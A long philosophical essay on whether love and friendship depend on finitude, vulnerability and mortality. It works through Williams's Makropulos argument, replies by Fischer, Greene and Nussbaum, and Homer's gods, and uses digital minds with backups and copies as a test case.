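# Finitude, vulnerability and mortality as conditions for love and care

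## What it means to say that love needs limits

Several philosophers hold that love, friendship and care depend on the limits of the beings who share in them. People die, lose one another and cannot manage alone, and there is only one of each person. The strongest version of the claim is that a being who could never die, lose anything or need anybody could not love at all, however kind or clever it was. Critics answer that this mistakes the circumstances in which humans happen to love for a part of love itself. The dispute draws on ancient Greek ethics, theology and the modern philosophy of death. It had little practical importance for most of its history because all known lovers were mortal.

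Digital minds, meaning actual or hypothetical minds that run as software, would be a test case for the claim that love needs limits. If such minds come to exist, whoever runs them might save a copy of one and restart it after an accident, run two of it side by side, or keep it going for as long as the hardware and money last. Would love and friendship be as good among such beings?

Whether love needs limits matters to anyone who thinks that artificial beings should one day replace humanity. *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, by the philosopher Derek Shiller, argues for this from the principle that people should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when they can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who comes to exist. Shiller assumes that designers will be able to give artificial creatures any morally relevant trait they choose, including the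 ability to fall in love, and could make them loyal, deeply caring and "eternally healthy". He concludes that once such creatures would live much better lives than humans and use resources more efficiently, the good and decent thing is for humanity to let itself dwindle in their favour, without force and perhaps over many generations. According to *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), Hans Moravec had already suggested something similar in 1988, and Marvin Minsky in 1994.

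If love needs limits, being "eternally healthy" may conflict with being "able to fall in love". Shiller considers a general version of this worry. He grants that lives go better under constraint, and that an obstacle worth overcoming may have to carry some chance of failure, but he replies that artificial creatures can be imperfect too. But he also counts ageing and death among the human shortcomings that designers need not pass on, and calls them a real limit on how well a human life can go. If love requires death in particular, the designers would have to include one of the defects whose absence was supposed to make the successors better off.

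### The argument

The case against digital minds has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Relational goods, such as love and friendship, require a certain limit.
2. Minds that have backups, that others can copy, or that need never die lack that limit.
3. So such minds are poorer in relational goods than humans are.

The conclusion covers only love and friendship. Digital beings might still be much better off than humans in health, knowledge or enjoyment, so an opponent of replacing humans with them also has to show how large a part love plays in a good life.

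The argument also fails unless both premises concern the same limit. A writer might support the premise about love with examples of hurt feelings, and the premise about digital minds by noting that software does not grow old. The conclusion would not follow, because something that never ages may still have feelings that can be hurt.

### Relational goods

The economist Luigino Bruni, in *Relational Goods*, traces the term "relational good" to four authors who arrived at it almost simultaneously: the philosopher Martha Nussbaum and the sociologist Pierpaolo Donati in 1986, and the economists Benedetto Gui in 1987 and Carole Uhlaner in 1989. For Gui, a relational good is an intangible product of an encounter, even one between a doctor and a patient or two customers in a shop, and a friendship is a series of such encounters, with the good as one component. For Nussbaum, the relationship itself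 is the good, so the good begins and ends when the relationship does.

The debate about love and limits needs Nussbaum's sense of relational goods, which are goods such as friendship, love and community that exist only between particular beings and consist partly in how those beings treat one another. Nussbaum introduced them in *The Fragility of Goodness*, her study of luck in Greek tragedy and philosophy. In the chapter *The vulnerability of the good human life* she points out that generosity involves other people, who "must be there to receive", whereas contemplation is nearly self-sufficient, because thought can be its own object. Relational goods also require reciprocity, so admiring a stranger from across the street does not count as one. Bruni quotes Nussbaum's reading of Aristotle, on which "mutual activity, feeling, and awareness" are so deep a part of love that without them nothing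 is left worth calling love.

Uhlaner does not count a good that anyone could supply anonymously as a relational good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on personal relationship goods draws a similar boundary. Its examples include companionship, sympathy and the trust that people give and receive in a relationship, in contrast to voting rights or social solidarity, which people can enjoy without ever meeting.

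This definition already contains two minimal limits. Nobody can have a friendship alone, and a friend is always someone in particular. But these limits give no reason to think worse of digital minds, since two of them could be there for each other just as two humans can. Defenders of the argument need a further limit that humans have and digital minds lack.

### Four limits

Four candidates tend to run together in discussion.

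- Limited time: a couple who marry at seventy know roughly how many summers they can expect.
- Openness to harm or loss: a father lies awake because his daughter is driving home on ice.
- Dependence: a man with a broken hip eats because his neighbour brings him dinner.
- Being one of a kind: a widow would not accept her husband's identical twin as a replacement.

Finitude means having limits, above all limited time, and mortality is one form of it. In *Agency, Scarcity, and Mortality*, Luca Ferrero (2015) defines mortality as necessary temporal finitude, meaning that a life has a beginning and an upper bound it cannot pass. On this definition, dying does not prove that one was mortal, because a creature with no such bound could still die in an accident. Even "limited time" may be too coarse, because Ferrero argues that human values depend on opportunities to act being scarce, which they could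 be even in an endless life.

Immortality can be necessary or contingent. A necessarily immortal person cannot die, even if they want to. A contingently immortal person has no fixed lifespan but can still die through accident, violence or choice. The philosopher John Danaher, in a post for the IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), divides contingent immortals into those whom injury or attack can still kill and those who can die only by their own decision. In his experience, most advocates of life extension hope for one of these two kinds of contingent immortality, while traditional ideas of heaven and hell often seem to involve necessary immortality. Samuel Scheffler, the best-known recent defender of the view that human values depend on death, aims his argument at necessary immortality. Danaher thinks some of the argument also applies to contingent immortality, which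 would remove some of the threats around which people organise what they value. How much of it applies is the important question for digital minds, because anything that runs on physical machines could be only contingently immortal.

Vulnerability means being open to harm, loss or hurt, whether or not one can die. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a paper on chatbots that speak like carers, uses Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds's division of vulnerability by source. Inherent vulnerability is part of the human condition and includes illness, emotional openness and mortality. Situational vulnerability comes from circumstances such as poverty or bereavement. Pathogenic vulnerability arises when a response meant to reduce harm makes it worse, for instance when a system built to comfort people deepens their dependency. The claim that love needs limits concerns inherent vulnerability,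 so defending it does not require defending poverty.

Emotional vulnerability, one part of inherent vulnerability, is being disposed to joy or pain according to how another person fares and how they treat you. It can exist without any risk of death. Charles Pinches, in First Things' *Friendship and Tragedy*, reports that Nussbaum later came to think Aristotle's picture of friendship was not fragile enough. Aristotle allowed for loss and grief, which come from outside a friendship. Nussbaum also wanted room for the anger and destruction that can arise within love itself, as in the story of Medea. Two immortal lovers would be safe from loss and grief of the kind Aristotle allowed for, but fully exposed to that anger and destruction.

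Dependence, or needing others in order to live or to live well, also does not always go with mortality. A hermit may be mortal and need hardly anyone, while an undying person might be unable to live well without company. Being one of a kind is easy to confuse with being irreplaceable. A loved one is irreplaceable if no equal or exact copy would do instead. The last tin of a discontinued paint is one of a kind, but a good match could replace it. Whether a person could have an exact copy and remain irreplaceable to those who love her is disputed.

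### Digital minds, backups and copies

Definitions of a digital mind differ over whether it must feel anything. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), a survey of 67 experts conducted in early 2025, defines it as any computer system with a capacity for subjective experience, including simulated brains. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses a looser definition, which allows for a mind with strong desires and few or no conscious experiences. The stricter definition is more useful for questions about love, because joy and pain at another's fortunes require feeling.

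Such minds are a supposition here, and the argument does not depend on any present system being conscious. The median expert in Caviola and Saad's survey gave a 90% probability that digital minds are possible in principle, but only a 4.5% probability that one would exist by the end of 2025. Caviola and Saad caution that their sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds likely or important.

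A backup is a stored record from which a digital mind can restart as it was when the record was made. A copy is another mind started from the same record, and it may run alongside the original. Backups and copies affect different limits. A backup made on Monday protects a mind against destruction on Friday, although the restored mind will not remember a friendship it formed on Wednesday. The backup does not protect the mind from being snubbed, and the mind still depends on electricity and on whoever keeps the record. Copying may mean that a mind is no longer unique, but it need not lengthen anyone's life. A mind with neither backups nor copies might still run for centuries. The premise about digital minds is therefore plausible for some combinations of technology and limit and plainly false for others.

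### How strong the claim is, and whom it concerns

The premise that love requires limits can be read in three ways. On the strongest reading, limits are a constitutive condition of love, part of what love is, as having an opponent is part of playing chess. On a second reading, limits are the usual cause of love. Danger and need commonly bring people together, but other things might do the same. On a third, limits make love better without being necessary to it, as the last days of a visit are often the sweetest.

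Pinches distinguishes three roles for friendship in Nussbaum's account. Friends give good advice, but other people could give it too. Perhaps only friends can give a person accurate knowledge of herself, which would make them indispensable, though still a means to something else. Nussbaum's own view is that friendship is part of what a good human life consists in. The second role is useful for thinking about limits because it shows that something can be indispensable without being constitutive. Suppose that human infants learn to love only because they are helpless. Helplessness would then be necessary for human love without being part of it, and a mind that acquired the same capacity by design would lack no part of love.

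It is also a mistake to infer that fragile things are good because they are fragile. Nicholas White (1988) accuses Nussbaum of this in *Rational Self-Sufficiency and Greek Ethics*, a severe review of her book. He writes that evidence that certain human goods are fragile does not establish that fragility is part of what makes them good. He also distinguishes being good in itself from being hard to lose. Feeding the hungry, for example, might be good in all circumstances, yet people could stop doing it tomorrow. White is criticizing her reading of Plato and Aristotle, but his distinctions hold whichever of them is right about the Greeks. Love between humans is precious and easy to lose, but showing that it is precious because it is easy to lose would take a separate argument.

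How much follows for digital minds depends on how strong the claim is. If limits are constitutive of love, a mind without them cannot love, however it is designed. If limits are only the usual cause of love, that conclusion holds only until someone finds another cause. If limits only enhance love, digital minds without them do lose something, but other advantages may make up for it. Friends with six hundred years together might have a better friendship overall, even if each evening meant a little less to them.

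It also matters whether the limit must apply to the lover, the beloved or the relationship. Suppose the limit is the risk of irrecoverable death, which Ana, a human, faces and a digital mind with backups does not. If the lover must face this risk, Ana can love the digital mind, but it cannot love her. If the beloved must face it, the reverse is true. If instead the relationship must be able to end, both can love, since a quarrel could part them and Ana's death would. In a world where only such minds remain, like the one Shiller imagines, the first two versions would rule out love altogether, but the third would not, because digital minds can fall out too.

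The premise about love has thirty-six versions, because it can concern any of four limits, in any of three strengths and any of three places. Some versions are hardly worth defending, and the best-known arguments address different ones among the rest. Puzzles about copying concern whether the beloved is unique. Martin Hägglund's notion of secular faith, devotion to something one knows one can lose, also chiefly concerns the beloved, but the limit is the risk of loss. Bernard Williams's argument that an endless life would become unbearably boring is about limited time, and the problem lies with the person who goes on living and runs out of things to want.

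## Elina Makropulos and the boredom of endless life

Williams took his example from *Věc Makropulos*, a comedy by the Czech writer Karel Čapek that opened in Prague in November 1922, and from Leoš Janáček's opera based on it. Emilia Marty, a famous singer, takes an odd interest in a hundred-year-old lawsuit between two families, and she knows things about a nobleman of the 1820s that nobody alive should know. She turns out to be Elina Makropulos, whose father served Emperor Rudolf II and tested on her an elixir that adds three hundred years to a life. She has since sung under a series of false names. In Williams's telling, she is 342 and has been 42 for three centuries. Her time is running out, and the recipe for the elixir is among the dead nobleman's papers.

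She treats people badly. Albert Gregor, one of the litigants, falls in love with her without knowing that he descends from the son she had with the nobleman. She wants old documents from him and otherwise brushes him off. His opponent, Baron Prus, gives her the recipe in exchange for a night with her and finds her ice-cold. When they learn that the baron's son Janek has killed himself for love of her, she is unmoved. Universal Edition's *The Makropulos Case, opera by Leoš Janáček* calls her an "unfeeling, cynical creature". According to the synopsis in Staatsoper Berlin's *Die Sache Makropulos* (2022), she meets every compliment with coldness or rudeness but grants a kiss to Hauk-Šendorf, a mad old man who had an affair with her fifty years earlier, when she went by Eugenia Montez.

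By the end, Elina has the recipe for the elixir but no longer wants it, saying that singing and silence are the same. She offers it to Kristina, a young singer, who burns it. Elina then dies in the opera, while Čapek's play ends with the burning. Hektoen International notes that the opera also drops the play's debate about the elixir and makes Elina more sympathetic. *Immortality and Meaning* (Burley, 2009) repeats Stephen Mulhall's complaint that Williams does not carefully distinguish the two works.

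Elina's trouble may be loneliness rather than boredom. She has to hide her age, she has outlived nearly everyone she was close to, and she is kind only to the one person who remembers her. Williams doubts that company would help. If everybody lived indefinitely, he writes, it would be "a world of Bourbons", after the French royal house said to have learned nothing and forgotten nothing, and it is unclear how much could ever happen in it.

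### Williams's argument

Williams starts from the Roman poet Lucretius's argument that death cannot be bad for the dead because they want nothing and so miss nothing. He answers that death is bad because it frustrates the desires people have while alive, though only some desires count against it. A conditional desire depends on the assumption that one will be alive. Someone who expects to go on living wants her tooth filled, but she doesn't go on living in order to have it filled. A categorical desire gives her a reason to go on. Williams's test case is a person who seriously considers suicide and decides against it. The desire that settles the question cannot itself depend on the assumption that he will be alive.

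Categorical desires can be modest. Pomona College lecture notes on Williams list enjoying friends and family, seeing the Grand Canyon and eating a meal. Gorman's *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited* gives the example of the desire to care for one's child. People also don't usually live for a single thing. In a later paper, Williams describes a "nexus of projects" and says that life loses its meaning only when all or most of them are gone.

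Williams sets two conditions on any endless life that a person could sensibly want. The survivor must be that same person, and the life must offer something to the aims she has now. John Martin Fischer, one of Williams's main critics, named these the identity condition and the attractiveness condition. Together they produce what Behrendt (2022), in *The Future Is Not What It Used to Be*, calls the longevity dilemma. If Elina's character stays much the same, only a finite range of experiences can appeal to her, and in time she will have had them all. If her character changes enough for new experiences to appeal to her, either she is no longer the same person or her life no longer has anything to do with what she wanted when she asked for more of it. Williams also considers a series of separate lives with the memory wiped in between, but rejects it because the next life would have no connection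 to the person's present aims.

This argument does not depend on living forever. It applies to any life long enough to exhaust a person's character, as Elina's was by the age of 342.

Gorman rebuilds the argument in a form that shows where the weight falls. Somewhat shortened, it runs:

1. Each categorical desire runs out after a finite time of pursuing it.
2. There are only finitely many categorical desires to pursue.
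3. So anyone who lives forever will at some point have none left.
4. A person with none left becomes permanently and intolerably bored, and then has no reason to live.

The third step is arithmetic. Satisfying ten thousand desires one after another, at fifty years each, takes half a million years, which still leaves an eternity to fill.

### Where the critics push

Fischer denies that every desire runs out. In *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994) he distinguishes self-exhausting pleasures from repeatable ones. Someone who climbs a mountain to prove that she has beaten her fear of heights has no reason to do it twice. Sex, good food, music and prayer are repeatable, and people return to them all their lives if they space them out. The objection is strong, but it works only if these pleasures are reasons to live as well as things people enjoy while alive. Gorman treats wanting to eat when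 hungry as a conditional desire, whereas in the Pomona notes, enjoying a meal is categorical. Both can be right, since a person might look forward to dinner enough to want to stay alive for it. It is harder to judge whether meals alone would still give someone a reason to live after ten billion dinners.

Fischer also asks why Williams demands something "utterly absorbing" at every moment of an eternal life, when mortal lives contain plenty of dull afternoons and remain worth living. Aaron Smuts makes the related objection that Williams requires an immortal to keep exactly the desires she has now, whereas people ordinarily have overlapping desires, dropping some and picking up others over time. Gorman thinks that both misread Williams, who means the boredom of having no projects at all. On this reading, an immortal can have dull afternoons and change her interests, and the problem arises only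 when there is nothing further to change to. But this defence depends mostly on the second premise, that the stock of possible desires is finite, and that premise is doubtful in a world that keeps producing new things to care about. To support it, Williams has to fall back on the idea that a person's character fixes in advance what she could ever come to want.

In 2005, Jeremy Wisnewski disputed the claim that an immortal person would lose her categorical desires permanently. A person may lose them all and later regain some, and an endless life leaves plenty of time for that. Burley replied that Wisnewski's thought-experiments do not show exhausted desires reviving. Much of this dispute depends on what counts as an exhausted desire. If a pianist grows sick of Chopin and returns to him after ten years, a defender of Williams can say that her desire to play Chopin was never exhausted. But on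 that understanding, nobody can tell an exhausted desire from a dormant one while the boredom lasts, so Elina could not have known that her desires were exhausted.

Other critics have asked what sort of boredom Williams means. Lisa Bortolotti and Yujin Nagasawa, in *Immortality without Boredom* (2009), distinguish situational boredom, which comes from a monotonous situation and lifts when the situation changes, from habitual boredom, a lasting lack of interest in nearly everything. Williams's argument requires habitual boredom, but repetition is mostly evidence for the situational kind, and people who suffer from habitual boredom have not usually done everything. Wisnewski suggests reading Williams's "boredom" as a technical term for lacking categorical desires, but Gorman objects that a sleeping beauty who has never formed any would then count as bored, which seems wrong. Gorman takes the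 boredom to be an emotional response to having nothing left to live for. This fits Williams's remark that it is "almost perceptual in character", a way of registering how little one's surroundings now offer.

Even granting Williams's framework, Gorman thinks that Williams proves less than he claims. Whether a very long life becomes intolerably boring depends on the person's psychology, and some unusual people might never reach that point, though no one has good reason to expect to be one of them. Larry Temkin, who has also written on whether longer lives are better, admits that his views, like everyone else's, rest on "mere speculation and imagination". Thomas Nagel could not imagine tiring of life and wondered whether Williams was more easily bored than he was. Burley concludes that neither side has firm grounds. That seems right about the claim that boredom is inevitable, which Williams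 needed for his strongest conclusion.

In *When Death Comes Too Late*, Hauskeller (2021) accepts the usual objections to Williams but says that they miss the point. On his reading, Williams needs to claim only that a person might run out of things to live for, and that anyone to whom this happens has died too late. Showing that boredom is avoidable refutes neither claim.

Hauskeller's version is much easier to believe, but it also applies to ordinary lives, since a man of eighty-five can outlive his reasons for living. The important questions are how the risk of dying too late compares with the risk of dying too early, and whether the person can choose to die. For a necessarily immortal person, who cannot, even a small risk is serious. If, for illustration, the chance of permanently losing interest in life were one per cent in each century, the chance of getting through a thousand centuries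 would be 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. Unless the risk falls quickly over time, she will almost certainly end up bored and unable to die, although this is not inevitable at any point. A contingently immortal person faces the same odds but can choose to die. Elina has to take the elixir again after three hundred years, and she declines. Williams's argument gives her a reason to refuse the second dose, but it does not seem to give her a reason to have refused the first.

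### Greene's very long life

Most of these replies defend endless life as Williams pictured it. Greene (2017), in *Value in Very Long Lives*, describes a different life and claims that it escapes the problem. The person living it has lived for a very long time but doesn't know how long. Her memory is as limited as anyone's, so she remembers her life only back to a point, and in less detail the further back she goes. She has fifty years left on her contract as a philosophy professor and expects to do something else afterwards, but has no idea what. She may die one day, but she isn't certain that she will.

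Greene argues that gradual forgetting answers Williams's worry about repetition, because boredom depends on how repetitive life seems. A diner who has forgotten an earlier visit to a restaurant can find the same meal at the same table fresh and exciting. Williams assumed without argument that people who live very long will remember everything, and the only forgetting he considered was a total loss of memory between one life and the next. Greene instead proposes a memory that is fairly accurate about the recent past and fades slowly. As long as events vary enough that memories fade before anything repeats, even an infinite life need never seem repetitive, and the person can keep a constant character throughout. He suggests spacing very similar events a few hundred years apart, to be safe.

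On many accounts, Elina is still one person even if she has forgotten her early centuries, because her memories overlap. She remembers the last century, and during that century she remembered the one before. A stricter view, on which a person exists only as far back as she can directly remember, would divide her long life among several people. Greene thinks few philosophers need to accept the stricter view, since most believe more than memory holds a person together.

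Greene replies to Scheffler that the deadlines behind human values need not come from death. Limited knowledge of the future and a fifty-year contract can also create pressure. Someone who lived forever might care more about the near future than the distant one, and if she gave no weight to anything more than a thousand years off, she would plan like someone with a thousand years to live. She might expect to retire one day into a machine that provides pleasant simulated experiences, and want to do the things that matter before then. Or she might devote herself to people with short lives, whose time is scarce. Greene also cites the philosopher Niko Kolodny's observation that small children care intensely about their parents' attention but hardly grasp their own mortality. If so, people do not need to know that they will die in order to care about someone.

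Greene acknowledges that his long-lived person is certain she will one day forget the details of how she lives now and the people she now cares about.

Greene mentions this forgetting almost in passing, as one more way in which the long life resembles an ordinary one, but it is a considerable loss for love. A diner can enjoy a good dinner just as much after forgetting the last one, but a friendship consists partly in a history that the friends share. Two people who stay together would not become strangers, because they would always remember the recent past, but they would forget how they met, and later whatever had replaced that memory. Old couples already forget most of their days in this way. Forgetting is worse when the other person has died or gone away. If Ruth loves her son and he dies at eighty, then in Greene's model she will eventually forget that she had a son.

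The forgetting also bears on Williams's second condition, that the future life should fit the aims one has now. Greene's account can satisfy it for most pursuits. If Ruth loves gardening and keeps her character, she will probably still love gardening in five thousand years, and it hardly matters that the garden will be different. But if she wants a longer life so that she can have more time with a particular man, a distant future in which she adores somebody very like him does not give her what she wanted. Greene has shown how a person could keep loving for as long as she lives, but not how she could keep loving the same people, which is why many people want longer lives.

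Nobody with a finite brain could live forever and remember everything, because, as Greene notes, an infinite memory would require an infinitely large brain. But this does not mean that Ruth must forget her son. She could keep a small, permanent store of memories of him and forget the lunches and the weather. She could do this for some of the people she meets in an endless life, though not all, so she would lose a good deal less than she would in Greene's model.

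### Does the argument touch love?

Even if Williams is right that endless life always ends in terminal boredom, his argument concerns how limited time affects the lover. It would make that limit a condition for love to last, not part of what love is. An endless being would eventually stop loving anybody, but nothing would follow about how well she had loved before then. Elina's case is at least consistent with her having loved well for two centuries, since she was already more than two hundred years old when she had her affair with the nobleman in the 1820s, bore him a son and left him the recipe.

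Elina's case is also poor evidence about lasting relationships, because she never had one. Her lovers aged and died, and she changed her name and moved on. Williams says that the same "patterns of personal relations" kept repeating, and Gregor's declarations would understandably bore a woman who has heard others like them for three centuries. She has grown tired of courtship, but nobody in the play has known her for that long, so Čapek's story cannot show whether a friendship of the same length would also go stale.

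Gorman's first premise is weakest when applied to people. The idea that a desire runs out fits tasks such as finishing a book or climbing a mountain. Burley would not call friendships or bringing up children "projects". He mentions this only as a point of terminology, but it matters here because a relationship with a brother, for example, is never completed. People also change, partly in response to those who love them, so they remain interesting in ways nobody could have listed beforehand. However, couples do get bored with each other, often within ten years, and if both partners had fixed characters and perfect memories, they might well end up able to finish each other's every sentence.

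Change is also dangerous, as Behrendt argues from a passage of Williams's paper that most readers skip. Williams says that if Elina's character stays fixed while her experiences keep varying, those experiences must happen to her without really affecting her, and she still ends up "detached and withdrawn". Behrendt calls this alienation and distinguishes it from boredom. A bored person withdraws because she has nothing left to care about, whereas an alienated person withdraws to protect what she still cares about from a world that is replacing it. Behrendt's examples are the closing of neighbourhood shops and the decline of manners, but the point also applies to people. Someone who married a shy botanist might find, eight hundred years later, that he has become a swaggering general whom she doesn't much like, and she would then have to change with him or pull away.

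Couples manage this over sixty years by changing together, a little at a time. If gradual change preserves a person's identity for that long, it is hard to say why it should fail over six hundred years. Williams could answer that her aims would drift too far from her original ones to satisfy his second condition. But if her aim was to be with this man, and she has been with him all along, her distant life is still directly connected to that aim. When love lasts, a shared history can provide the connection that Williams expected a constant character to provide.

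Boredom and love are also compatible up to a point. A daughter can be bored by her father's story about the flood the fortieth time she hears it and love him no less. Williams's terminal boredom rules this out, because a terminally bored person has nothing at all to live for, and wanting to be with one's father is something to live for. So he cannot cite such boredom as proof that love will end. A person whose love supplies even one categorical desire is not terminally bored, and Williams needs a separate reason to think that love must end. His argument that only a finite stock of experiences suits a fixed character was supposed to provide one, but for the reasons above, it doesn't carry over well to other people.

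### A mind whose boredom could be edited

Greene's most general reply to Williams bears directly on digital minds. People already treat depression and anxiety by altering the brain, and nobody thinks that a patient who recovers has become someone else. If mental states depend on physical ones, then controlling the physical states would also make it possible to control boredom. Anyone who claims that endless life must be boring therefore has to show that a person could not survive having her boredom removed, and Greene finds no good argument for that in Williams or elsewhere. He is discussing humans and future medicine. For a digital mind, the alteration might mean changing stored values, though it is unclear whether anyone could find the right ones.

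Williams's description of boredom as almost perceptual suggests an objection to editing it away. If boredom detects a real lack in a person's surroundings, then removing it is like disconnecting a smoke alarm. A digital mind edited to delight in its ten-millionth game of noughts and crosses is content, but it is odd to say that its life has gone well. This objection is fair for pointless pastimes but weaker for love. When a woman recovers from depression and enjoys her children again, the treatment has not fooled her, because they were always worth caring about. An edit that restores a digital mind's interest in an old friend could be like that.

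Other edits would be worse. A designer could make a digital mind unable to tire of one particular person, whatever that person did. Its affection would not fade even when it had good reason to, such as the person's cruelty. Fixing its pleasure in someone at a constant level would remove its emotional vulnerability along with its boredom. A drug that did the same to a human would be just as damaging, and the damage in either case would not depend on how long the lover lives.

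Designers face a similar choice about memory. Until its storage ran out, at least, a digital mind with complete recall would come closer than any human could to Williams's Bourbons, who forget nothing, and so would be the most likely to find its friends predictable. Its designers could instead give it the fading memory Greene describes, but then it would forget people. They could also let it choose whom to remember.

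## Homer's gods and the need for one another

In the fifth book of Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus refuses immortality without having tried it, unlike Elina Makropulos, who refused more life after three centuries. He has spent seven years on the island of the nymph Calypso, who wants to make him deathless and ageless and keep him as her husband. Zeus has now ordered her to let him go. Over a dinner of mortal food for him and nectar and ambrosia for her, she tries once more to persuade him. She says that if he knew how much he would suffer on the way home, he would stay and become immortal, and that she is surely no worse to look at than the wife he longs for. Odysseus agrees that Penelope is shorter and plainer, since she is mortal and Calypso will never die or grow old. He still wants to go home, and if some god wrecks his ship, he will bear that too.

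Odysseus counts Penelope's mortality against her and gives no reason for choosing to go home, so the scene supports the idea that love needs mortality less than it seems to. Van Nortwick and Hardy (2024), in the Dickinson College Commentaries, think he could not have explained himself without offending Calypso. They take him to be choosing a life in which he can act and make a name, since on her island the world would forget him. A chapter of *Political Theory on Death and Dying* puts more weight on his love of what is his own, which is strong enough for him to accept death along with it. On both readings, he chooses the life he wants even though it means he will die.

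In the same poem, a sea god tells Menelaus that he will not die but will go to the Elysian fields, where it never snows, because his wife Helen is a daughter of Zeus. Nobody offers Odysseus immortality together with Penelope and Ithaca. He chooses a mortal life with her over immortality without her, but Homer leaves open whether he would have accepted immortality with her.

Calypso shows that an immortal lover can still be hurt. Van Nortwick and Hardy describe her as in pain, deprived of love and unable to understand why she can't have the man she wants.

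### A friend who became a god

Aristotle asks in the *Nicomachean Ethics* (book VIII, chapter 7) whether people really wish their friends the greatest goods, such as becoming gods. Friends wish each other well for the other's own sake, so it seems that they should. But Aristotle thinks that friendship ends when friends become too unequal in virtue, wealth or anything else, and a god is further above a human than any king. Someone who wished for a friend to become a god would therefore be wishing for the friendship to end. The friend would lose something too, since friends are among the good things in life.

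Aristotle answers that to wish someone well for his own sake is to wish him well as the kind of being he is. One therefore wishes a human friend the greatest goods a human can have. He adds that perhaps one doesn't wish the friend all of them, since everyone wishes good things for himself most of all.

The puzzle depends on the distance between the friends and has little to do with death. If two friends became gods together, neither would be above the other. Aristotle's answer might still count against the change because, like Williams's identity condition, it raises the question of whether the god would still be the person for whose sake one had wished the change. But his answer gives no reason to think that two gods could not be friends.

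Aristotle thinks that a friendship can survive a good deal of inequality and that nobody can fix the exact point at which the distance between friends becomes too great. In the next chapter he describes mothers who give their children to others to bring up. They go on loving the children and are content to see them doing well, although the children don't know them and can't love them back. Evidently, one person can love another even when the distance between them rules out friendship.

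### Nussbaum on the virtues

Near the end of the *Ethics*, Aristotle makes fun of the idea of virtuous gods. He asks whether they would make contracts, return deposits or stand firm in danger, and to whom they would give money. He concludes that gods spend their time in contemplation, and that the happiest human life is the one most like theirs. Many later writers have agreed that such virtues make little sense for gods. Urquhart, in *Human Order*, asks what sense it makes to call a god courageous, and thinks that virtue really matters only among beings who are "mortal, needy, and frail".

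In *Mortal Immortals*, a chapter of her 1994 book *The Therapy of Desire*, Nussbaum used the same observation to argue that humans should not want to be like gods. She was developing an argument of Lucretius, who compared life to a banquet that comes to a natural end. In her view, human values are inseparable from the limited time in which people live, and removing finitude, "mortality in particular", would bring "the death of value as we know it".

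Nussbaum argued, one virtue at a time, that human virtues depend on mortality. Courage is a way of acting and reacting in the face of death, so beings who cannot die cannot have it. Moderation is managing appetite in a creature that too much food or drink can make ill and eventually kill. Justice and generosity concern the distribution of things like food, which matter because people need them to live. She also thought that human love gets some of its depth from the willingness to die for a friend or a country, which immortals could not have.

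She then extended the argument to whole relationships. If children did not need parents to survive and grow, and citizens did not need a city to live, human relationships would increasingly take on the "optional, playful character" that Homer gives to the gods. She added that people pursue many activities so intensely because they know their opportunities will run out, a claim Samuel Scheffler later developed.

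Homer's gods behave this way in the eighth book of the *Odyssey*. The smith god Hephaestus catches his wife Aphrodite in bed with Ares and traps them in a net. He calls the other gods to come and look, and they roar with laughter. Hermes says he would happily change places with Ares, even in the net. Poseidon guarantees payment of a fine, the lovers go free, and Aphrodite goes to Cyprus to bathe. By contrast, when the mortal Paris runs off with Helen, it leads to a ten-year war.

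Nussbaum's examples rest on different limits. Courage, as she defines it, needs the possibility of death, but moderation needs only the possibility of illness, and justice needs only that some people lack what others have. The dependence of children is different again, because an infant who could not die might still be unable to walk, speak or feed itself. First Things' *Moral Luck and the Fragility of the Good Life* quotes her as writing in an earlier book, *The Fragility of Goodness*, that there is no courage without the risk of death "or of serious damage". That wording already allows immortals to be brave, so long as something can seriously damage them.

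*And All Shall Be Changed*, a paper on virtue in the Christian afterlife, likewise finds the claim about finitude compelling even apart from mortality. For example, in the Gospel of Luke, a poor widow who gives two small coins gives more than the rich do, because she has so little. Similarly, someone with ten dollars who gives it all is more generous than someone with a thousand who gives ten. The comparison requires limited means, but it would hold even if both donors lived forever.

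### Fischer's reply

Fischer (1999), in his *Contribution on Martha Nussbaum's The Therapy of Desire*, finds the argument suggestive but doubts that values would become unrecognisable without death. He answers several of her examples in turn.

Fischer thinks courage needs only something to be afraid of, and an immortal could face horrible pain, disfigurement, financial ruin or separation from the people she loves. Children would still need parents to protect them from physical and psychological damage, and if the parents failed, both would suffer. A fair distribution of resources might still be necessary to give some people a decent standard of living, even if nobody's survival depended on it. Fischer doesn't discuss moderation separately, but an immortal who drank too much could still ruin his marriage, even if the drinking didn't harm his health.

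Fischer suggests that immortals may have even more reason than mortals to work at a marriage, because theirs could fail too and the misery after a separation could last indefinitely. He admits that an immortal could console herself with the thought of an eventual reconciliation or a happier marriage later on, but she would also face the prospect of long periods of suffering and many more failures. In a light-hearted example from his own profession, he argues that immortal philosophers could still have reason to be proud of publishing in a leading journal, even though they could keep submitting papers until one got in. The journals would be at least as hard to get into, there would be no limit to the number of rejections, and after a few centuries colleagues might ask why someone had published only one paper.

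The case of children is stronger than Fischer makes it. If an infant could not die but could still feel hunger, a parent who neglected to feed it would still be at fault, even though the child was bound to survive. The child would stay hungry for as long as the neglect lasted, with no death to end its suffering. Its parents would have at least as much responsibility as ordinary parents, and their relationship with it would not be playful.

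Homer's gods also need one another more than Nussbaum's description suggests. In the *Iliad*, two giants shut Ares up in a bronze jar for thirteen months, and he would have perished there if Hermes had not got him out. When Hephaestus's mother throws him out of heaven because he is lame, two sea goddesses, Thetis and Eurynome, take him in and hide him for nine years. Much later, when Thetis comes to ask him for armour for her son Achilles, Hephaestus says that he owes her his life and must repay her in full, and he gets to work at once. His friendship with Thetis is as serious as any between mortals in the poem, and it began when he was in trouble and she helped him.

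A defender of Nussbaum could reply that the gods usually recover from what happens to them. When the mortal Diomedes wounds Aphrodite in the hand, she runs crying to her mother, who heals her at once. Her affair with Ares seems to do her no lasting harm. If the gods are frivolous, the most likely reason is that almost nothing that happens to them has lasting consequences. Immortality rules out one such consequence, death, but immortals could still suffer others, such as a betrayal they never forget. Fischer has in mind immortals who suffer, lose people and have to live with it, and he seems right that their values would be much like ours.

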